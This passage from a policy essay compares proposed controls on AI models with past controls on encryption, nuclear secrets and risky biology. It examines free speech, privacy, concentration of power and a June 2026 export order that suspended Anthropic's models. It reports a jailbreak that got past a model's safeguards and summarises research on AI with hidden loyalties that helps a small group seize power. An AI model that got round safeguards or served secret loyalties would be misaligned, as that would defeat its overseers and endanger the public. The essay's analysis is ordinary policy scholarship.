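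Dutch officials, meanwhile, saw an export licence as the only legal tool available to them, according to a Dutch speaker's slides from a 2015 meeting in Geneva, published by UNODA (2021), the UN's disarmament office. European rules required a licence for certain applied research with military uses but exempted fundamental research. Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) reports that Fouchier could have faced six years in prison for publishing without a licence. According to CIDRAP News' *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies* (2012), the Dutch rules were still holding up his paper on 20 April 2012, after American officials had dropped their objections. He applied under protest and received the licence that month.

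Fouchier's employer, the Erasmus Medical Center, challenged the licence requirement in court and lost in 2013. CIDRAP News' *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* reported that similar Dutch studies would also need a licence. In the summer of 2015 an appeals court annulled the ruling because the centre had already received its licence and had nothing left to sue over. No court finally settled whether Fouchier's work was fundamental research, or whether the government could demand a licence for a scientific article.

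Koos van der Bruggen, a Dutch expert on biosecurity, told Arms Control Law that scientists still assumed they needed a licence. He also thought that an article in a Dutch journal might not formally need one, although it would reach the rest of the world within minutes. American officials had faced the same problem with ciphers on the internet.

### Controls on research and on custom DNA

The advisory board thought that officials should identify dangerous work at the start of a project, before anyone had written a manuscript. American rules have since moved in that direction, mainly through conditions on federal funding. A March 2012 policy required federal agencies to review research they funded on certain pathogens. In 2014 the government paused funding for experiments that might make influenza or two groups of coronaviruses more dangerous, and in 2017 it replaced the pause with case-by-case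 review.

In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end funding for dangerous experiments of this kind in countries such as China, and to suspend it elsewhere until officials had written a new policy. Privately funded laboratories are much freer, and the order told officials to work out how to close that gap. Laboratories that keep the most dangerous pathogens must register and accept inspections regardless of funding, but that rule governs possession of the pathogens, not knowledge about them.

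Possessing a virus matters less once people can build it from its genetic sequence. The known stocks of smallpox sit in two guarded laboratories, but researchers have long been able to read its genome. In 2018 Canadian scientists reported making horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from DNA they had ordered by mail for about $100,000.

Screening DNA orders is meant to restore a physical barrier at the point of sale. A company that makes custom DNA compares each order with the sequences of dangerous pathogens and toxins, asks a specialist to examine any match, and checks who the customer is. The US government has published voluntary guidance on this since 2010. In 2024 it told institutions with federal research money to buy only from companies that screen. Trump's 2025 order called for a replacement within 90 days, but the deadline passed without one. Senators from both parties introduced a bill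 early in 2026 to make screening compulsory.

Screening has several gaps:

- Some companies do not screen, and a buyer who means harm can look for one.
- Laboratories can buy machines that make short pieces of DNA on the premises.
- Software can miss disguised orders. When MIT researchers sent such orders for pieces of the 1918 influenza virus to 38 suppliers, 36 shipped them.
- AI can redesign a toxin so that its sequence no longer resembles the original. Microsoft scientists showed in 2025 that screening software missed many such designs, and then helped to improve it.

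The first gap matters most for enforceability because an attacker can choose a supplier outside a voluntary scheme. A rule covering every seller would therefore be far more effective than a voluntary scheme covering nearly all of them.

Biosecurity researchers have also proposed controls on the data that biological AI models learn from. Under a scheme published early in 2026, most biological data would stay open, and access would be controlled only for the most dangerous new data, such as measurements linking a virus's genes to how well it spreads. The scheme resembles filtering language models' training data, except that it would restrict the data at the source for every developer. As with the nuclear rule, scientists would have to decide what belongs in the restricted class, but that class would be much smaller and data would remain open by default.

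### The cases compared

The table sets these cases beside encryption and the two kinds of AI model.

| | Encryption | Nuclear weapons | Dangerous biology | Closed AI models | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst harm | A plot that police fail to detect | Destroyed cities, nuclear war | A pandemic | Possibly mass death, not yet shown | The same, with no way to withdraw the model |
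| Physical bottleneck | None | Plutonium or enriched uranium | Laboratory, materials and custom DNA, all easier to get than before | Chips for training, and the developer's own computers | Chips to run the largest models |
| Who holds the knowledge | Any competent programmer | Many physicists for a basic design, few for advanced ones | Thousands of trained biologists | A few companies | Anyone who downloads the weights |
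| Civilian value | Very high | High for energy, low for weapon designs | High, for vaccines and surveillance | Very high | Very high |
| Foreign availability | Hundreds of products by 1999 | Five countries had the hydrogen bomb in 1979 | Laboratories in many countries | Few foreign equals | Strong Chinese models |
| Did the control last? | Mostly lifted by 2000 | The secrecy rule and material controls, yes; the court order, under six months | The request for redaction, a few months; laboratory rules, yes | The June 2026 order, 18 days | The US government has not barred publication |

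Judges and legislators have accepted the risk of mass death as a reason for secrecy, and the Atomic Energy Act shows that such a law can survive for eighty years. Defenders of AI controls can fairly cite it against anyone who says that governments may never restrict knowledge. But the controls that most plausibly prevented harm relied on something scarce and hard to hide. When officials tried to hold back Morland's article and Fouchier's paper, they delayed publication by a few months. These two cases don't show that secrecy never works, because a secret that was successfully kept would not have led to a lawsuit.

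Access to a closed model can be controlled at the developer's computers, much as access to plutonium can be controlled at reactors and guarded stocks. The protection is weaker in one way, because a thief can copy the weights without removing the originals, and the owner may not notice. Limits on training chips are even more like controls on fissile material, but they constrain countries and companies that want to build a model and do much less to stop a person from using one that already exists.

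Published model weights resemble Howard Morland's 1979 article on hydrogen bomb design, except that a reader of the article still needed a nation's industry to build a bomb. Someone who downloads a model to plan a biological attack still faces physical barriers such as DNA screening, but none of the older precedents offers a physical control for attacks on computers.

### Who uses the nuclear comparison for AI

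In 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang argued that governments should keep dangerous AI from terrorists much as they do nuclear material. They wanted governments to track advanced chips as they track uranium, and developers to protect their models' weights.

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor rejected non-proliferation as a model for AI the same year. They argued that it would be very hard to enforce because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and the cost keeps falling. They also argued that it would concentrate AI in a few companies whose failures would affect everyone. They would rather strengthen defences at the point of attack. Their objection is weaker against controls on the newest chips, which few factories can make,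 than against controls on knowledge.

Zhang and Henderson apply the nuclear precedent most literally in *AI "Born Secret"?*, where they argue that the Atomic Energy Act may already apply to AI. If someone can extract weapon designs from a model's published weights, the weights themselves might be secret from the time training put the designs there. The government could then use existing law to seek an order against publishing such weights. With a closed model, whose developer can filter the answers, perhaps only the answers would be secret. Zhang and Henderson want the government to set clear thresholds before it seeks such orders, because smaller developers would otherwise not know when they had crossed one. They rely heavily on Warren's decision, which binds no other court.

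Zhang and Henderson doubt that restricting information is the right approach. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a nuclear bomb on paper from public sources, and he concluded that the government should guard plutonium better. Zhang and Henderson suggest that if an ordinary person with an AI model could soon do the same, governments may do better to intervene at a later stage of building a weapon.

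The US government has its strongest legal power over model weights in the nuclear field, where an attacker with a perfect design would still need plutonium. It has no equivalent power over biological information, even though the materials are easier to get. Congress could extend the born-secret rule to pathogens, but the secrecy would do much more harm than it does for bombs. Few civilians need to know how a hydrogen bomb works, whereas a doctor tracking a new strain of influenza may need the same facts an attacker would want, and would have to wait for an official to release them.

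## Privacy, free speech and concentration of power

The defenders' fifth premise is that the harm AI controls do to liberty is bearable. Opponents of the encryption controls complained that the rules censored programmers, exposed private messages and gave officials too much power. Opponents of AI controls make the same complaints, some of which are stronger now than in the 1990s.

### What the courts decided about encryption code

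Daniel Bernstein was a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley when he wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. He wanted to publish the source code and a paper explaining it, but the State Department refused the permission he needed for both, so he sued. In 1997 Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled that the controls were a prior restraint, a legal bar imposed before publication, which US courts treat with great suspicion. According to MTSU's encyclopedia entry *Bernstein v. United States Department of State*, she also found that licensing officials had too much discretion and that it made no sense to free printed code while controlling the same code online.

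In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed with her by two votes to one. The judges first decided that source code could be speech, even though a computer can also run it, because cryptographers write it for one another to read, much as mathematicians write equations. They made no such finding about object code, the ones and zeros that a computer executes.

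They then examined the licensing system. Officials decided case by case whether an export was consistent with national security and foreign policy, a standard vague enough to let them turn down an author they disliked. The panel did not need proof that anyone had done so. When a government licenses speech, American courts require safeguards against abuse:

- officials must decide within a short, fixed time;
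- a court must be able to review the decision promptly;
- the government must go to court and justify a refusal.

The encryption rules lacked these safeguards. Officials had 90 days to decide an application or pass it to the president, but the president had no deadline, and the applicant had no right to challenge a refusal in court.

The panel's opinion has no legal force today because the Ninth Circuit withdrew it later in 1999, when it agreed to rehear the case with more judges. Before the court could rule again, the government relaxed its rules and, according to Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, settled with Bernstein and let him post Snuffle.

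A similar case did produce a ruling that stands. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his website for his course on computers and the law. The government let him print them in his textbook but not post them online. A district judge ruled against him in 1998 because he considered code in electronic form "inherently functional". On 4 April 2000 three appeals judges unanimously reversed that decision, which the ACLU called a legal first (*In Legal First, Federal Appeals Court is Unanimous*). Chief Judge Boyce Martin wrote for the court that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to share ideas about their work.

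But in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit did not strike down the export controls. It accepted that national security can outweigh free speech, and that what encryption code does is relevant to the government's case for regulating it. Because the rules had changed that January, the court sent the case back to the lower court to consider whether Junger could still challenge them.

Other courts have since limited the protection that code gets as speech. In 2001 another appeals court held that the First Amendment applied to a program for unlocking copy-protected DVDs, but it still upheld an order against distributing the program. *The Open-Weight Paradox* is therefore wrong to claim that courts have consistently applied strict scrutiny, their most demanding test, to limits on publishing code.

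### Whether model weights are speech

The law professor Robert Post (2000) explained in *Encryption Source Code and the First Amendment* why code only sometimes counts as speech. He distinguished speech that the First Amendment covers, meaning judges must apply free-speech law, from speech that it protects, meaning the government loses. Free-speech law does not normally cover contracts and product warnings, even though they consist of words.

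For Post, First Amendment coverage depends mainly on whether the code is part of a public discussion. An article about a cipher deserves the same coverage whether it appears in *Scientific American* or on the internet. But someone who buys encryption software on a disk never reads the code, and the seller isn't taking part in a public discussion, so regulating that sale looks much like regulating computer hardware.

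Post added that a law can affect speech by restricting a tool. A film projector is not speech, but requiring a licence for every projector would raise a free-speech question, because people need projectors to show films. He compared encryption to an envelope, since people would write less freely if the post office banned envelopes.

Published weights are a mixed case under Post's test. Some researchers download them to study a model and publish what they find, but most users simply run it. Post's point about projectors seems stronger for language models than for encryption, because a model can help someone write, while encryption protects what they have already written. But that argument is about access to models, so it applies to closed models too.

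Rozenshtein argues that the reasoning in Bernstein's case does not extend to weights. A programmer can read a few lines of source code and understand the idea, but weights are billions of numbers, and even a skilled engineer has to run the model or analyse them with other software to learn anything from them. He uses Orin Kerr's example of a padlock. Handing someone a padlock is an excellent way to teach them how it works, but if that made the padlock speech, almost everything would be speech.

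Rozenshtein accepts that users may have rights of their own, since the government could not ban a video game just because nobody reads its object code. But he thinks most users do not need the weights, because they use AI models through a company's service. That answer was reasonable in 2024 but less reassuring after the June 2026 order, which cut off every user's access to two closed models.

The lawyer Michel Paradis gives the best reply in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (2024). He separates an AI system's algorithms, which are instructions, from its weights, which are data. A language model's weights represent a huge collection of human writing chosen by people. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer differently from one trained on MSNBC. In 2024 the Supreme Court treated social media companies' choices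 about which posts to show as a form of editing, even when software carries them out. Paradis thinks the choices behind a language model deserve the same treatment.

He also argues that speech doesn't have to be readable. The First Amendment protects music, even though nobody can read the pits in a compact disc and a melody doesn't state an idea. Chinese officials inspect models' training data because they understand that a model can carry a political outlook.

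The parallel with newspaper editing is imperfect because a model answers whatever the user asks with new text that nobody chose. Paradis also limits his argument to language models, and assumes that a model of protein folding gets only the protection the law gives scientific data. Specialised biology models might therefore be easier to restrict than chatbots.

Even if Paradis is right, the government could still restrict some models. Under strict scrutiny, a law must serve a compelling purpose and be narrowly drawn. Preventing mass deaths is plainly a compelling purpose. A rule that applied only to models that fail a biological weapons test would have a fair chance of being narrow enough, much better than a ban on every model above a certain size, which is the kind of law Paradis singles out. No court appears to have settled whether weights are speech, and Trevino and Nikolich (2026) were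 still exploring the question in *Securing the Weights* in April 2026.

The free-speech objection is therefore probably weaker for weights than it was for Bernstein's source code, because people rarely use weights to explain ideas to one another. For AI research papers and the source code that trains a model, the objection is as strong as it was for Bernstein's code. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, wants supporters of open AI to stop relying on the old slogan and look for good test cases. Ball thinks the fact that the technology is a large *language* model should count for a lot.

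### What a closed model's owner can see

The privacy objection to AI controls starts from the fact that the company behind a closed model ordinarily receives every question in readable form. The Clipper chip, by contrast, would have let police listen to a call only after they had recorded it and obtained both halves of a key. In January 2026 a federal judge ordered OpenAI to give 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, to news organisations that were suing it over copyright. The Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese* points out that OpenAI could comply only because the conversations were on its servers.

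A rule against publishing capable models therefore pushes people who want one towards services that can observe them. Alex Gladstein of the Human Rights Foundation makes this argument in *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, a November 2026 essay in the Journal of Democracy. He imagines a dissident in Iran, India or Thailand who needs AI to plan a protest before morning. If she asks ChatGPT or Claude, the company has a record that a government can demand or a spy can steal. Closed services also tend to require a credit card from a recognised bank, which many people under authoritarian rule do not have. Gladstein says his foundation has helped dozens of activists use AI, for example to build apps for the families of jailed dissidents.

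Gladstein's evidence comes from his own work with activists, and he calls open weights the "only way" for a dissident to use AI safely. A defender of controls can reply that planning a protest does not require a model that can design a virus, so a narrow rule would leave the dissident with the open models she needs. The defender can add that a private model does not help if the police seize her laptop or infect it with spyware. Gladstein also concedes that the models that fit on a phone are too weak to run the assistants activists want.

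Laptops due in late 2026 have up to 128 gigabytes of memory, enough for a model with about 120 billion weights at one byte each. The Chinese model Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights and would need the memory of about 22 such laptops. Activists who want the strongest open models will still have to rent computers, and the owners may be able to see what they do.

The privacy objection is weak against a rule that stops a few dangerous models and leaves good private ones available, but strong against a ban on all large open models. In the 1990s it applied more evenly to encryption controls, because any weakening of encryption exposed everyone who used the weaker product.

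Privacy also conflicts with safety here, because monitoring is one of the main advantages of closed models. Anthropic could block the scientists it suspected of weapons work in September 2026 only because it could see how they were using Claude. As with filters, most of the people a monitoring system flags will be innocent. Suppose a service has 100 million users, of whom 100 are planning an attack. A system that flags 90 percent of the attackers and one innocent user in 1,000 will flag 90 attackers and about 100,000 innocent people. If staff read all the flagged conversations, more than 1,000 innocent people lose some privacy for each attacker found.

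A company could reduce this loss by monitoring only for a few dangerous subjects, deleting other records quickly and requiring a court order before it tells the police anything. The company can promise these limits more easily than outsiders can verify them, and governments in other countries may want it to name their critics.

### Identity checks

The June 2026 order shows how limits on who may use a model can affect people outside the target group. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI*, report that Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time. To exclude foreigners, it would have had to ask all users, including Americans, for proof of citizenship. The order also applied to foreign nationals inside the United States, and up to 70 percent of technical staff at the leading laboratories are foreign-born.

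Identity checks can deter speech as well as inconvenience people. Post notes that American courts have struck down laws against anonymous political leaflets because some people will not speak if they have to give their names. A person who must show a passport before asking a model about abortion or a corrupt official may decide not to ask. Most encryption users in the 1990s faced no such check, because Americans could use any cipher within the country without telling the government.

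Identity checks would also miss the most dangerous users. A state-backed group can buy or forge identities, and Chinese laboratories have already opened thousands of fraudulent accounts with Anthropic. Checks make more sense for a small number of sensitive functions, such as unfiltered help with virology, where most applicants are professionals who already prove their identity to obtain samples. Everyone else could keep using the ordinary model without identifying themselves.

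### Who ends up holding powerful AI

Opponents also fear that controls will leave the best AI in the hands of a few companies and the government. Three providers already account for about 88 percent of the AI that American businesses use in production through programming interfaces, according to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026), whose author works for Reflection, a company with an interest in open models. The market became this concentrated without any American ban on open weights, but a ban could make the concentration harder to reverse. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that rules penalising open weights would favour closed systems.

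In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn that AI could help a small group seize power. In the past, people who tried to do this needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the government running, and some of those soldiers and officials refused. If AI systems do that work, a small group may no longer need other people's cooperation. Davidson and colleagues worry in particular that leaders could deploy AI that is loyal to them instead of the law, that someone could build a secret loyalty into systems that others trust, or that a few people could have sole access to abilities such as superhuman hacking or military planning.

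Controls on access to AI could make sole access by one group more likely. The encryption controls carried much less of this risk, because they left criminals and foreign governments free to use strong ciphers and gave no company an advantage over the state. Publishing a model's weights would prevent sole access, but so would giving access to legislators, courts, independent evaluators and several rival companies without letting the public download the model. Publication would not stop a general from deploying loyal military robots, because citizens would have the software but no robots. It would help researchers look for hidden loyalties in the model, provided that the government used the model they had examined.

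Defenders of controls answer that open release gives authoritarian governments the same tools. In his July 2026 post for Anthropic, Dario Amodei wrote that such governments could use powerful AI to gain permanent military superiority or to repress their own people very deeply. But he thought it "irrelevant" whether the models had open weights, since the most dangerous model might be one that a government trains in secret and gives only to its army. If so, a ban on open weights does little against China, which can build its own models. It might do more against a small dictatorship that cannot, although such a government could buy a service from a foreign company.

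A publication ban, then, takes more from dissidents than from the police if a dictatorship has its own AI laboratories, and takes something from both if it does not. The claim that openness arms dictators is therefore weakest for the most capable regimes.

### Dependence on someone else's models

Limits on foreign access extend the problem across borders. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that the day after the June order, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, a free model that any business could download. Rio de Janeiro's city government then published a model built on China's Qwen, and a Japanese laboratory advertised its own model as free of export-control risk. Graylin and Rosenwasser call all of these responses to American policy. That is plausible for the advertising, but training a leading model takes much longer than a day, so the releases must have been well under way before the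 order.

A foreign hospital or ministry that relies on an American service now has reason to fear that the US government will cut it off. A downloaded model avoids that danger but may make its users dependent on the developer in other ways. An essay in Lawfare compares China's free models with its telecom projects in Africa, where cheap equipment led to long-term dependence on the supplier.

China may also stop giving its best models away. In July 2026, its commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank. The most restrictive option was to bar public release. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes an emerging policy under which basic models stay free, leading ones go through a security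 review, and the most sensitive stay in China. In October, Beijing announced draft export controls, which CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* treats as a possible turn away from China's longtime support for open weights.

If China restricted its best models, countries that had already downloaded Chinese models could keep using them, which is an advantage over an American service that can be withdrawn suddenly. But the downloaded models would grow out of date. Chinese restrictions would also weaken the argument that American controls are futile because Chinese models will replace whatever the United States withholds. If both governments restrict their best models, the controls prevent more misuse, but everyone outside the two countries depends more on Washington and Beijing.

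### Which controls raise which objection

The objections do not apply equally to every control. The table compares the three main types.

| Control | Free speech | Privacy | Concentration of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of closed services | May discourage people from asking about sensitive subjects | The main objection, since the company can read every request | The company, and any government that can compel it, learns what people ask |
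| Limits on foreign access | Users lose a tool for writing and research | Serious if enforcement requires proof of everyone's nationality | One government decides which countries get the best models |
| Bans on publishing weights | The developer may not share them, and outsiders cannot study them | Serious for people who need a capable private model | Capable models stay with the companies that own them |

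No single control avoids all three objections. People who prefer monitoring to bans on open weights have to address the danger to dissidents, and a government that limits access instead of monitoring has to decide which nationalities qualify.

### High stakes and emergency powers

A danger of mass death can outweigh some objections based on privacy and free speech. In 1979 a judge blocked publication of an article about the hydrogen bomb, largely because he thought wrongly allowing it would be much worse than wrongly banning it. If a model would clearly help someone start a pandemic, a developer's wish to publish its weights counts for less, and so does a user's wish to ask it about viruses in private.

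The risk of abuse is different because it can grow with the stakes. The more powerful the technology, the more an official can do by controlling who has it. Suppose a control prevents 100 units of harm but does 20 units of harm to privacy and adds a risk of abuse equivalent to 120, for a net loss of 40. If AI becomes ten times as dangerous, the control prevents 1,000 units, and the privacy harm may still be 20. But if the risk of abuse also grows tenfold, to 1,200, the net loss rises to 220, even though the privacy harm is now small compared with the harm prevented. If the risk of abuse had started at 30 instead of 120, the control would have produced a net gain of 50 at first and 680 later. Defenders therefore can't rely on the size of the danger alone, and need safeguards that keep the risk of abuse below the harm prevented. Bostrom's proposal for near-universal surveillance raises this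 problem in its most extreme form.

Recent events in the United States give this concern some support. EFF reports that Anthropic refused to let the government use its models to kill people autonomously or spy on Americans, and that the Pentagon then labelled the company a "supply chain risk", in effect barring agencies and contractors from doing business with it. A court blocked the sanctions while the case continued. EFF, which filed a brief on Anthropic's side, regards them as illegal retaliation. When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June, EFF could not say whether this was further punishment or a misguided security measure. Graylin and Rosenwasser reported by 1 July that the administration had extended restrictions to OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which makes punishment of a single company a less complete explanation. But the June order set no published threshold, so outsiders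 had no standard for checking it.

The safeguards that the Ninth Circuit panel looked for in 1999 address this concern, and Congress could require them even if weights are not speech. The bills before Congress in 2026 differ in how fully they provide these safeguards. The AI Kill Switch Act would leave an emergency order in force during an appeal. The FRONTIER Act would set time limits on its orders, but the developer would have to ask for a hearing. Anthropic's draft comes closest to the panel's standard, because the government would have to persuade a judge before it could halt a model.

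The usual argument for emergency powers is that getting a judge's approval takes time. That argument is strongest for a model already on sale, because each day of delay allows more misuse. Even then, a law could let officials suspend the model immediately and require them to justify the suspension to a court within days. The same arrangement would work for weights that a developer is about to publish, since a wrongly delayed release can go ahead the following week.

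## Secret evidence and trust in official warnings

An official who restricts a technology may have good reasons to keep the evidence secret. Proof that a foreign army has obtained an AI model could reveal how American spies found out, and proof that a model can design a pathogen could contain the design. The public then has to decide how much to trust the official without seeing the evidence.

The value of an official warning depends heavily on how often officials raise false alarms. Suppose one new tool in ten is seriously dangerous, and officials warn about 90 percent of the dangerous ones. If they also warn about 30 percent of the harmless ones, they give nine correct warnings and 27 false ones per 100 tools, so a tool they warn about has only a 25 percent chance of being dangerous. If they warn about just 5 percent of the harmless ones, that chance is 67 percent. Nobody knows the real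 rates, but outsiders could eventually check a few of the claims officials made during the encryption fight.

### What the secrets of the encryption fight were worth

President Clinton's 1996 order kept the facts about foreign encryption products secret, and three years later the NSA gave Congress predictions that outsiders could not test. The National Research Council's committee had already examined how much such secrets mattered. Its 13 members with clearances thought the public could debate the policy without the secret details, because they mattered for running operations but not for choosing the general policy. The three members who had not seen the secrets signed the same report.

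The finding suited the committee's question. The committee decided that encryption does more good than harm, a judgment that depends mainly on how banks, companies and criminals use it, and little of that information was classified.

The government also classified Skipjack, the cipher inside the Clipper chip. The NSA certified it as reliable, according to Froomkin, but cryptographers distrust a cipher they cannot examine. In 1993 the government therefore let five outside experts study it, including Dorothy Denning, who publicly defended the Clipper chip. The panel found no shortcut for breaking it. Skipjack's keys had 80 bits, 24 more than those of the standard cipher, and each extra bit doubles the work of trying every key. If the cost of computing halved every 18 months, breaking Skipjack would take 36 years to become as cheap as breaking the standard cipher was in 1993.

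The panel seems to have been right about the cipher. After the government declassified Skipjack in 1998, academic cryptographers found a shortcut for breaking a version with 31 of its 32 rounds of scrambling, but not the complete cipher. However, the panel's report covered only the cipher, and the flaw Matt Blaze found in 1994 was in the escrow mechanism, which the panel had left for later. An expert on ciphers also could not vouch for how officials would treat the escrowed keys. Froomkin points out that the agencies issued the rules for releasing keys without a specific law or public consultation, and could change them at any time, perhaps without telling anyone.

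The FBI later greatly overstated how often encryption blocked its searches. In 2017 and 2018 its director, Christopher Wray, said that agents had been unable to open about 7,800 phones and other devices in a single year, despite having legal authority to search them. In May 2018 the FBI admitted to the Washington Post that programming errors had led it to count devices more than once. The true figure was probably between 1,000 and 2,000. The published number was not classified, but only the FBI had the list behind it. The mistake may have been innocent, and police really were locked out of many phones, but the bureau had used the number for months to argue for a change in policy before correcting it.

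### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and the less filtered Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted organisations. A source close to the company, quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), said Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and heard no objection.

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. Officials had approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos, but Anthropic later added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms company that the administration suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic had quickly cut off a telecoms company when the government asked.

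On Thursday 11 June Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told White House officials, and later Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, that Amazon's researchers had found a way past Fable's safeguards. Axios reports that at least five other companies also called officials. According to a source at Anthropic, at 1 p.m. on Friday the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat" that it did not describe. Anthropic kept them running, and at 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

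Lutnick required Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting either model or giving access to any "foreign person", including its own foreign employees, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone that night.

Reports differ on whether Lutnick gave a reason for the restrictions. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reports that he gave no basis for them. Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that he cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Reporters at both agencies had seen a copy of the letter. Both accounts can be accurate if Lutnick named a danger without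 giving evidence of it.

### Two accounts of the jailbreak

David Sacks, who advises the White House on AI, gave the administration's account on X. According to Fortune (2026), he said that a trusted partner of both sides had found the jailbreak, and that Amodei had refused when officials asked him to fix it or withdraw the model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes him as saying that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety.

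Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the same night, said the government had given the company only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It said the technique had turned up a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, gave more detail. Less capable models, including GPT-5.5, had found the same flaws in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic also disclosed that Fable had written code showing how to exploit one flaw, a fact the company had not mentioned on 12 June. All eight other models it tried could write the same code.

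Anthropic ran the tests itself. Moussouris supported the company after reading Amazon's report, but Anthropic had chosen to show it to her. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had a strong financial reason to keep quiet and is less likely to have invented the problem. Nobody has named the other five companies, so outsiders cannot judge their motives.

The jailbreak cannot explain the whole order, because it bypassed Fable's filters, and vetted organisations were already using Mythos 5 with fewer filters. Fear of foreign spies would explain why Lutnick restricted both models. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a report that officials were worried about a China-linked group that had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. That report had a single source, and Anthropic said nobody had raised the matter with the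 company.

### The legal theory

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell one company privately that it now needs a licence, with no public consultation. Rozenshtein thought the legal basis was at least plausible. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a research group, told Herrera and Nolan that it was on "very shaky legal ground". Critics found three weak points:

- **Countries.** Lutnick cited a rule on military intelligence that applies to particular countries, yet his order covered the whole world. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) found public evidence for the risk itself but called a worldwide requirement on that ground "without precedent".
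- **Procedure.** Lutnick also relied on a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technology. In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter dated 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans asked whether the department had followed that law's requirements for consulting other agencies and the public.
- **Exports.** Someone who sends a question to a model receives an answer, not the model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that under the department's own 2016 rule, potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

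The department could reply that a foreign laboratory can copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Harvard Law Review compares this with object code, from which engineers can, with much work, reconstruct a program's source code. Export rules do not treat giving object code to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the possibility of copying a model may not be enough to make access to it an export.

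No court ruled on the order. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government in Washington and asked the judge to set the order aside. The shutdown had cut off Legion's developers in Canada, according to NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access*. Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, said the government could do the same to OpenAI, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reports that Legion dropped its claims after the government withdrew the order.

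### How the suspension ended

On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he said the department had evaluated the "diversion risks" and that suitable safeguards were in place. He withdrew the rest of the order on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable returned the next day.

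By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time. It had also promised the government earlier access to new models, plus staff and computing power to test them. Lutnick reserved the right to bring the licence back if the company broke its commitments, and the law firm Spencer Fane titled its commentary *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

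Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, gave the fullest official explanation in July. Asked at a House hearing about Jassy's call, he would not confirm or deny it, S&P Global (2026) reports. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model." He said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's testing centre, was responsible for such assessments. He also said the order had not gone through, or needed, a review by other agencies.

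The department does not appear to have published that evaluation or a reply to the four representatives, who had asked for one by 26 June. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers have tested both its old and new safeguards and agree that they are extraordinarily strong. If so, the jailbreak was a weak reason for the order. But foreign spies could still steal or copy a model with strong filters, so the official explanation may be true, though the public cannot tell whether it is.

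Kessler also described an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June as the current framework for releasing advanced models. It invites developers to share models with the government up to 30 days before release, and R Street notes that it rules out mandatory licensing. Ten days after the signing, the administration imposed a licence anyway. Kessler told the committee that companies now know the department has "tools" at its disposal if they don't cooperate.

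### Why secrecy is harder to judge with AI

Officials have a better case for some secrecy about AI than they had about encryption. The NSA's secrets were largely about what it could intercept, and publishing them would have reduced the intelligence it could collect without showing anyone how to mount an attack. If a model can help someone make a dangerous virus, the most convincing proof is the instructions it produced, which an attacker could follow. The advisers who reviewed the bird flu papers faced the same problem.

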